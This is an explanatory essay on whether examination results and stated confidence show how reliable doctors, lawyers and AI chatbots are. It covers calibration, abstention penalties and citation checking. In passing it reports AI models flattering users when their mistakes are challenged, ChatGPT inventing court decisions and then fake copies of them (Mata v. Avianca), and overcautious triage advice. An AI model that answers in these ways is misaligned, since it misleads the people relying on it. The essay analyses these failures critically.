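### From examinations to practice

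#### Doctors

Doctors' examination scores predict how their patients fare. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, the difference is about three deaths per 1,000 patients. Doctors' end-of-training ratings did not predict any of the patient outcomes studied.

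In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for the American medical licensing examination. In Pennsylvania, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. But differences between physicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. The National Board of Medical Examiners produced the study as part of its own research into whether the examination is valid.

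British postgraduate examinations also predict which doctors are more likely to be sanctioned by their regulator. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, compared results in two sets of these examinations with sanctions by the General Medical Council. Doctors near the bottom of the range of marks were about 12 times as likely to have been sanctioned as those near the top.

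Even so, a low mark is weak evidence about a single doctor. If the regulator sanctioned 1% of doctors with average marks, a twelvefold difference between the extremes would mean sanctions for about 3.4% of doctors near the bottom and 0.3% near the top, so more than 96% of the low scorers would never receive one.

Wakeford and colleagues also found that practical examinations, in which doctors take a patient's history or examine someone, predicted sanctions better than written tests of knowledge. Deaths and sanctions are only indirect evidence about factual errors, since patients can die and doctors can lose their licences for many other reasons.

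#### Lawyers

The link is weaker for lawyers. UC Law SF (2025) describes a study by its dean, a long-standing critic of the bar examination, and colleagues of 524 recently licensed lawyers in Nevada. Supervisors, other lawyers, judges and the lawyers themselves rated their work, and the ratings had little relation to bar examination scores. Nearly half of those who had failed at their first attempt did as well as or better than those who had passed, which is roughly what one would expect if the first result did not predict how well they would do at work. According to Nevada Lawyer (2023), only the judges' ratings showed a modest correlation with scores, and only on the written parts of the examination.

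However, a bar examination may measure something useful that colleagues' ratings miss. Among the American hospital doctors, examination scores predicted deaths but ratings did not. The Nevada study also covered only people who eventually obtained a licence, so it can't show how those who never passed would have performed.

Disciplinary records avoid the problem of subjective ratings. In the 1980s, four American states stopped letting some law graduates practise without taking the bar examination. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, found that lawyers admitted without it received public sanctions at similar rates to other lawyers in the first ten years of their careers. Small differences then appeared and grew somewhat after twenty years. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* reports equal rates of public discipline in Wisconsin for lawyers admitted with and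 without the examination, though it mentions a few studies that link poor bar results to misconduct. All these lawyers had law degrees, so the evidence suggests the examination adds little to what the degree already shows.

#### Chatbots and members of the public

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing examinations, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial led by the University of Oxford that tested whether that knowledge helps people at home. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use either a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.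 Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the main results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

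People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. Little of the models' knowledge of diseases reached their users. Even without a user involved, the models gave wrong advice on what to do in more than four cases out of ten.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that about half of the mistakes seemed to happen because users left out important symptoms. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't mention their location or frequency. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

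Two other participants started from the same description of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room. It told the other, who had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room. Bean and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that slight changes in wording produce very different answers, but sudden onset is a medical fact that could reasonably change the advice. GPT-4o's mistake was to reassure the first participant without asking how the headache began.

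An examination does not include this questioning. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* points out that whoever writes an examination case has already gathered and arranged the facts. In ordinary practice, gathering them is much of the job. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) cite a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients from the referral letter and history alone.

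The trial's participants were acting out invented illnesses, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. No group consulted a doctor, so the trial can't show how much better a doctor would have done. The models tested are several generations old, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

Newer models still tend to answer too soon. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent vague opening messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", to recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to ask first, this didn't happen in any conversation, but the models didn't always ask the right questions. When a patient who was vomiting had diabetes and had skipped insulin, only one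 of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, even with the instruction. The study used only four cases, and the researchers wrote both the cases and the instruction.

Newer models haven't clearly improved at judging how urgently someone needs care either. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models 45 descriptions of health problems that real people had posted online, and ran each description ten times per model. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. The most accurate was o1-mini, an older model, at 74%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of 450 attempts, and in all but one of those it recommended more urgent care than two physicians had.

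That is excessive caution more than ignorance, and it mostly leads to unnecessary appointments. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the test provides little evidence about the more dangerous mistake of underestimating urgency. Hua and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health made that mistake in more than half of emergencies, advising people to seek care within a day or two instead of going to hospital. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the way researchers set up the test.

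### When experience helps

Experience improves some judgements and only makes people more confident in others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had built their careers on opposite views of experts, with Kahneman studying their errors and Klein their successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The field must be regular enough for reliable signs to exist, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

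Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public sign of how the share will do.

The political forecasters whom Philip Tetlock studied were highly educated and experienced, but their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead, which means that more experience could not have helped.

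Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them.

In most professions, people are better at some parts of the job than others. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Clients should therefore ask whether an adviser regularly finds out about mistakes on the kind of question they are asking. The rarity of published corrections suggests that reporters often don't find out about theirs.

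Years in practice are a poor guide to whether skill is a sign of reliability. Wakeford and colleagues found sanctions against 0.5% of British doctors in their first decade after graduating and 3.1% of those in their fifth. They presume that longer careers give problems more opportunity to arise. The figures don't show whether a doctor's factual knowledge improves or decays.

The theory is about human intuition, but its conditions suggest where a model's training might fall short. A model gets an enormous amount of practice at predicting text, with immediate feedback on which word came next, but that feedback doesn't show whether a patient recovered. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, similarly suggests in The Star that the models give poor advice on urgency because they have learned from many textbooks and case reports but have much less experience of the open-ended decisions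 that doctors learn to make in practice.

Extra training in a field doesn't reliably fill this gap. *PSEBench* (2026) tested 15 models on sorting reports of patient safety incidents according to a written policy. The three models with extra medical training came last, behind general models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are probably much smaller than the leading models, which may explain part of the difference, but medical training was still not a sign of reliability at this task. Some general models that usually reached the right verdict were poor at noticing when a report lacked necessary information.

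### From the bar examination to a case summary

These findings bear on a common inference: "It passed the bar examination, so I can trust its case summary." The argument needs four premises.

1. *The model passed.* Grant this, though a pass means less if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training text.
2. *People who pass can summarise a case accurately.* This is probably true of most lawyers, but they learned to do it by reading judgments at law school and at work. The evidence from Nevada and Wisconsin suggests that the examination adds little.
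3. *What connects the two skills in people also connects them in models.* Nothing above supports this. A person needs careful reading for both tasks. A model might pass largely by recalling legal rules from its training text, while an accurate summary requires it to follow the document even where the document departs from the usual rule.
4. *This summary is as good as the model's usual work.* A pass describes average performance over many questions. It can't show that the model has reported this particular judge's decision correctly.

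A defender of the model can reply that the gaps are closing. In the tests by Kopka and colleagues, GPT-3.5 failed all ten attempts on 49% of the cases, while the newer o4-mini-high did so on only 9%. But the share of cases with both right and wrong answers rose from 11% to 44%. The defender can add that researchers now test models on actual legal work, including research questions from law firms and drafts based on a case file. The main problem in the Oxford trial, that users left out information, is also less serious here because a user can upload the whole judgment.

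This is a good reply, but it replaces the argument instead of defending it. Someone who knows how often a model's summaries contain a material error doesn't need its examination result. A law firm can measure that rate by having the model summarize judgments that its own lawyers know well. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 20 summaries in a row contain no material error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 summaries without an error.

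## Whether confidence tracks correctness

Someone who can't judge an answer from the question or the adviser's credentials can still notice how sure the adviser seems. Schneier and Sanders think this cue works with people, who often admit ignorance, but not with models. Testing whether it works takes two measures, because an adviser's average confidence can match its accuracy without being any lower on the wrong answers.

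### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. OpenAI illustrates it with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she gives 20%, and so on for every number she uses. One common way to measure the mismatch is:

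calibration error = sum over all confidence levels c of (share of answers given at c) × |share correct at c − c|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates an adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, which scored the error-predicting programs, works here too:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one) + ½ × P(the two have equal confidence)

Confidence that is useless for finding errors again scores 0.5. In the table, three invented advisers each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

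| Adviser | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 90% | 80 | 72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| | 40% | 20 | 8 | | |
| E | 100% | 80 | 72 | 18 points | 0.75 |
| | 90% | 20 | 8 | | |

Adviser C is perfectly calibrated, but a client with time to check 20 answers can't tell which to choose and can expect to find 4 errors. With D, she checks the 20 answers given at 40% and finds 12 errors. E is badly overconfident, but E's less confident answers are the same ones as D's, so checking them also finds 12 errors. A client who knew E's record could read "90%" as "40%". Rules like this can often repair poor calibration, but none would make C's answers easier to sort.

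### How sure doctors are of their diagnoses

In an American experiment, 118 general internists each diagnosed four written cases, receiving the history first and then the physical examination and test results. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They asked for more reference material on the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty. But the more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested, and extra tests can reveal a mistake.

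*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (Frey, Braun and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for 24 physicians who worked through 111 simulated cases of hormonal disease. They misdiagnosed 47% of the cases, and their median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether they were right or wrong.

Studies like this exaggerate overconfidence to some extent. Frey and colleagues started with ten cases and kept the five that had caused the most errors in a pilot. They also excluded endocrinologists and didn't tell the participants that all the cases were endocrine. A doctor whose confidence matches her accuracy on ordinary patients will look overconfident on cases chosen because they mislead doctors. Some errors were also partial. In the case with the most errors, many physicians recognised Cushing's syndrome but missed that a lung tumour was causing it. Still, the choice of cases doesn't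 explain why the physicians were no less sure of their wrong diagnoses than of their right ones.

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 medical residents in the Netherlands and the United States each diagnosed eight cases. On average, residents were 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. They also took slightly longer over the wrong ones, 129 seconds against 115.

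Confidence was much less informative for comparing one resident with another. Residents' average confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in their average accuracy, though the true relationship may be stronger, because eight cases give only a rough measure of each resident's accuracy. On these figures, a patient learns something when a doctor sounds less sure than usual, but almost nothing from how confident that doctor sounds compared with another.

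### How sure professionals are of facts

Diagnosis requires judgement as well as knowledge, but *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* used questions that were closer to plain factual ones. This national survey tested 206 anaesthesiology residents on 13 items about how doctors establish brain death. The residents answered 80.9% of the items correctly but were confident in only 64.2% of their answers, so they were underconfident. They were right on 90.8% of the answers they were confident in and 63.3% of the rest.

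We can calculate from these figures that the residents' less confident answers made up 36% of the total and contained about 69% of the errors. The AUROC is about 0.7, so confidence is useful for identifying errors, but half the residents made at least one error with high confidence.

The survey also offered "I do not know" as an answer, which allows a direct test of the premise that people admit their ignorance. The residents chose it for 4.4% of all answers, although 19.1% of their answers weren't correct, so at most 23% of the failures were admissions of ignorance. The rest were wrong answers. The residents weren't confident in many of these, but a client would have had to ask to find that out.

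More training doesn't reliably make confidence more informative. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, medical students, residents and certified dermatologists diagnosed skin conditions from images. The students were the least accurate and the most overconfident, which supports the idea that people who know more judge their knowledge better. But the certified dermatologists were no more accurate than the residents. In *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge*, medical students' knowledge grew over ten semesters, but their ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones did not improve.

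Professionals may also be confident about subjects related to their own. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that clinicians often answered questions about medical statistics incorrectly, and that they were confident in both their right and wrong answers. This problem affects patients when they ask a doctor what a positive test result means.

### Three kinds of model confidence

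A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it calculates while writing, a percentage it states when asked, or the tone of its answer. These can indicate different levels of confidence, and most users see only the tone.

#### Internal probabilities

After the first stage of training, a model's internal probabilities are often well calibrated. In OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions, the probability the model gave an option at that stage closely matched how often the option was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for outputs its developers want.

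Good calibration at the first stage doesn't prevent hallucinations. A model with no information about someone's birthday can correctly assign each date a probability of 1 in 365 and still write "7 March" without showing the reader that probability.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect of preference training on four families of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In preference training, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions before and after this training. Overconfidence, the average confidence minus accuracy, rose in all four families, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

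Discrimination hardly changed either, with AUROC shifting by less than 0.02 in every family. The models had become like Adviser E. When Moon flattened all of a model's probabilities by a common factor, most of the added calibration error disappeared. This correction is available to developers but not to people reading the chatbot's answers.

The correction may also fail on a new kind of question. Moon had the models judge whether their own answers were correct, then adjusted the probabilities to match how often they were right on a set of trivia questions. On a second set, about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, the models gave only the answers with an adjusted probability above 75%, but fewer than 75% of those answers were right. When Moon used the second set for the adjustment and the first for the test, the adjusted probabilities were too low.

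Internal probabilities are also harder to interpret in long answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how uncertain models with up to 8 billion parameters were about each next token as they wrote. Uncertainty rose sharply where a false claim began, then fell by half within a single token, because the rest of the claim was easy to predict once it had begun. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a false claim was also about 1.7 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one. A warning system that relies only on this uncertainty could therefore catch the first fabrication and miss those built on it. These models are small by current standards, but the mechanism is a reason to distrust a fluent paragraph that follows a doubtful claim.

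#### Stated percentages

In mid-2025, most models' stated confidence was very poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for most of the models, none of which answered even 30% of the questions correctly. A model would have an error of that size if it answered 20% correctly while claiming to be at least 90% sure of every answer. These figures are more than a year old, and current models answer far more hard questions correctly.

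Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that put 0% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all right.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared people's stated confidence with that of four models on trivia questions, predictions of American football games and Academy Awards, and a picture-guessing game. Both people and models tended to overestimate how well they would do, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. People adjusted their confidence after performing poorly but the models did not, Neuroscience News reports in *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, although ChatGPT's calibration was closer to people's than that of some other models.

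This fits the evidence from SciPredict, in which experts were right more often on experiments they rated as more predictable, while models were not. Schneier and Sanders therefore have some support on stated confidence. The human advantage is smaller in the medical studies, where some doctors were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

#### Tone

Direct measurements of tone are harder to find. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes inaccurate answers written in polished, confident language, but gives examples and expert opinion rather than a rate. It also mentions a Harvard study in which management consultants challenged a model's mistakes. Instead of correcting them, the model used more persuasion, including flattery. If that is common, asking "Are you sure?" could make a false answer more convincing.

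When a model does express doubt, a reader who stops after the first sentence may miss it. Moon told models to abstain when they were unlikely to be right. Another model, used as a grader, counted 20.4% of the replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these abstentions weren't stated in the first sentence. In three of the four model families, hardly any were stated there.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

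Developers can partly control how often a model admits ignorance, because they choose the tests they use to compare models. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for an unhelpful answer and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations, so a model might still score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting ignorance.

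On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini but also gave many more wrong answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when told always to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

The last column shows that GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more of the questions. It scored lower in the ordinary test only because it declined to answer so many of them.

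The remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to tell the model the price. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. To see why, multiply the expression by 1 − t, which gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, or simply q − t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the first penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

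| Chance of being right | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Expected score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.8 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first rule and abstain under the second. Most tests in effect set t = 0, so any guess is worth making. AA-Omniscience's net score takes off one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers and told candidates so in advance.

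Stating the penalty for a wrong answer lets the same model guess in a quiz but withhold an uncertain answer about a lift's maximum load. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to use one level of caution for everything.

Ranking models mainly by accuracy gives developers a reason to build models that guess, but that doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from test scores. The incentive evidently didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5-mini, which declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Preference training can also make a model overconfident, and raters who like firm answers could encourage guessing even without a leaderboard.

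### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. When the penalty was one point, telling the models about it raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved less.

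But the models responded far too little to penalties of 3 and 9 points. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at t = 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

A second part of the experiment tested how the scoring would affect developers' choices. The researchers added a filter that made a model abstain when two of its attempts disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the filter reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer comparing accuracy would have rejected the filter. With open rubrics, the filter improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. This result supports the claim about incentives better than the models' own behaviour does.

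Moon found that small models can appear to follow the rule when they are not following it. With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, the 12 versions tested abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at 0.9 than at 0.5.

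In a further test, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. This suggests that not knowing their own accuracy was only part of the problem. Two somewhat larger models did much better at the comparison, but their abstention rate on real questions rose by only about three points as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

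Other studies find the same gap between stated confidence and behaviour. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for wrong answers increased, even when they had expressed considerable doubt. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found evidence that confidence still affects whether a model abstains. It gave models the same 1,000 questions twice, allowing them to abstain the second time. It modelled abstention as a function of both confidence and question difficulty, to separate a model's doubt about its own answer from a general habit of declining hard questions. However, models seem to apply their own threshold. In earlier work that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47%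 of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

Rewarding abstention may work better than punishing errors. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is 2q − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when q is above 70%. According to Moon, models in that study responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty, although a model that maximized its expected score would respond to both.

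Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone worried about a drug interaction, for example, doesn't write "answer only if you are 99% sure". A chatbot's developer could set the threshold in advance, but would then have to guess how serious each question is. The categories right, wrong and abstained also leave out many honest answers, such as "I would guess 1987, but check".

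### Training models to state their doubts

If instructions aren't enough, developers can build the penalty into training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. At t = 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. According to the study, this gives the model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right.

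Training one model to follow any threshold is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which researchers picked a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The attempt failed, and the researchers attributed this to the mixture of thresholds making it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

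Moon trained OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 2,300 trivia questions with confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 17% of test questions at a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, and 31% at 0.5, although a stricter threshold should never produce more answers. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" removed nearly all of the trained caution at 0.75, raising the share of questions answered from 1% to more than 93%.

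Training with four thresholds worked better than training with two. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But the request for brevity still undid the effect, and at 0.75 the model did no better than if it had always abstained.

Moon trained three versions of OLMo 3 on the percentages they stated, and two of them ended up like Adviser C, claiming 29% confidence in about 99% of their answers. Since the model got roughly a third of such questions right, this was much better calibrated than its earlier claims of near certainty, but it was useless for deciding which answers to trust. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different percentages. When Moon kept only the answers with a stated confidence above 75%, that model scored above zero. Both models are small, so these results show what can go wrong but don't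 establish a limit on what larger developers can achieve.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if they overestimate how certain its answers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal probabilities. UC Irvine (2025) describes the two differences the study examined. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the answers and the model's own. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers' confidence and the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

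Readers generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A user who asks for more detail because an answer seems doubtful may therefore be reassured without learning whether it is true.

Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using more doubtful language when that confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed. Readers can therefore use a model's doubt when it is expressed, and much of the problem is that the default wording leaves it out.

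Basing a model's wording on its internal probabilities works only as well as those probabilities do. It is encouraging that preference training left the ranking of answers almost intact. Long answers are harder, because a model's uncertainty can vanish one word after it begins a false claim. Wording based on that uncertainty would then sound confident again partway through the claim.

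## Claims the reader cannot check, and citations that do not support them

Readers can still look up an answer when they can't tell whether it is right from the question, the adviser's skill or the adviser's confidence. This works only for claims that they can check and that are worth the effort of checking. Other claims are unverifiable for those readers, though someone else may be able to check them easily. For example, a pharmacist can check in a minute a claim that her customer can't check at all. Many chatbots now attach citations to their answers, which should let readers check more claims, provided that the cited pages exist and support the answers.

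### Four obstacles to checking

Sometimes a reader cannot check a claim because no known evidence settles it. A chatbot may give William Shakespeare's date of birth as 23 April 1564. This traditional date may be correct, but it is a guess, because the parish register records only his baptism, on 26 April, and no known document gives the day of his birth.

In other cases the evidence exists but the reader has no access to it. When a company settles a lawsuit on confidential terms, a written agreement records the sum, but a shareholder who reads a figure in a chatbot's answer can't check it against that agreement.

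A reader may also have the evidence and be unable to judge it. A patient can ask for the slide of her breast biopsy, but she can't tell by looking at it whether the cells are atypical.

Finally, checking an answer can take more effort than the answer is worth. Passenger lists in an archive might show which ship brought someone's great-uncle to Canada, but few people would travel to the archive to check. Researchers face a milder version of this problem. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, models took seconds to answer background questions for systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess all the research on a question. Evaluating and fact-checking the answers took 10 to 60 minutes per review. An hour of checking is reasonable for a review that will guide treatment, but hardly anyone would spend that long on a passing question.

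A reader can pay for a day in an archive or a second pathologist's opinion, and a court can order a company to disclose an agreement. But neither payment nor a court order will reveal Shakespeare's birthday, so the only reliable answer is that nobody knows it.

### Relying on people who know more

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that someone else does. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Someone who refused to depend on others would end up with fewer and cruder beliefs. Hardwig concluded that deferring to an expert is often more rational than working things out alone.

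His argument assumes that the expert, or somebody the expert relies on, has looked into the question. A chatbot without web search doesn't investigate anything before it answers. A thermometer doesn't either, but people sensibly trust it because someone has compared it with other instruments and found it reliable. Trusting a model for the same reason requires knowing how reliable it is on the kind of claim in question.

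Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether further experts agree
- credentials and other assessments by people who can judge expertise
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

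Goldman warned that quick, polished replies can make a debater look better informed than she is, and language models produce such replies on any subject. He put more hope in track records, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Most people can't calculate when the next eclipse will occur, but they can look up on the predicted day and see whether the astronomer was right.

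The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), used the term "credence quality" for a quality that buyers can't judge even after the purchase. After a surgeon removes her appendix, a patient feels the same whether or not it was diseased, so she never learns whether she needed the operation. A surgeon who both diagnoses and operates could therefore sell unnecessary operations without losing customers.

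A chatbot's developer gains nothing from a particular false date, so the motive is different. But the lack of feedback should have a similar effect. Users don't abandon a product over errors they never discover, so competition between developers will do little to reduce those errors.

### What protects clients who cannot check

Clients who can't check a professional's advice still have some protection. A regulator can take away a doctor's licence. A lawyer who gives negligent advice may have to pay damages. Colleagues and former clients remember how earlier advice turned out. In many settings, someone with the opposite interest also examines the claim, as when a lawyer looks for mistakes in her opponent's brief.

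A general chatbot has no licence to lose, and its users can be penalised for its errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Researchers may face penalties too. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that including an invented reference in a manuscript can sometimes be provable misconduct under US federal rules. These penalties give users a reason to check a chatbot's claims, but they don't make unverifiable claims easier to check.

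A model's track record is easier to check than a professional's. Testers can ask a model thousands of questions and publish the results, whereas few patients could find out how often their doctor is wrong. But developers replace their models every few months, and the record covers only questions with known answers.

Chatbot users most obviously lack an opponent to challenge the answers they get, for example when they ask a legal question at home. In *Mata v. Avianca*, by contrast, the airline's lawyers and the court challenged decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The two lawyers who had cited these decisions at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking an adviser for its evidence does not check its claims if it can invent the evidence too.

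### From checked claims to unchecked ones

Without these protections, a user may reason that the chatbot was right whenever she could check, so it is probably right when she can't. Suppose she gets 100 answers, checks 30 of them and finds 29 correct. Let k be the share of answers she checks, a the accuracy of those answers and u the accuracy of the others:

overall accuracy = k × a + (1 − k) × u

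Here k is 0.3 and a is about 0.97, but she cannot learn u from her checks. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall accuracy could be anything from 29% to 99%. To conclude that the overall accuracy is about 97%, she has to assume that u equals a, meaning that the answers she cannot check are right as often as the ones she can.

That would be a fair assumption, apart from sampling error, if she had picked the 30 answers at random and checked each one, however hard it was to check. But people mostly check what is easy to check, and there are two reasons to expect models to do better on those claims. Many people have usually written about a fact that is easy to look up, so it also appears often in the training text. And developers can reward right answers in training only if they can tell which answers are right, so models get more of this training on questions with known answers.

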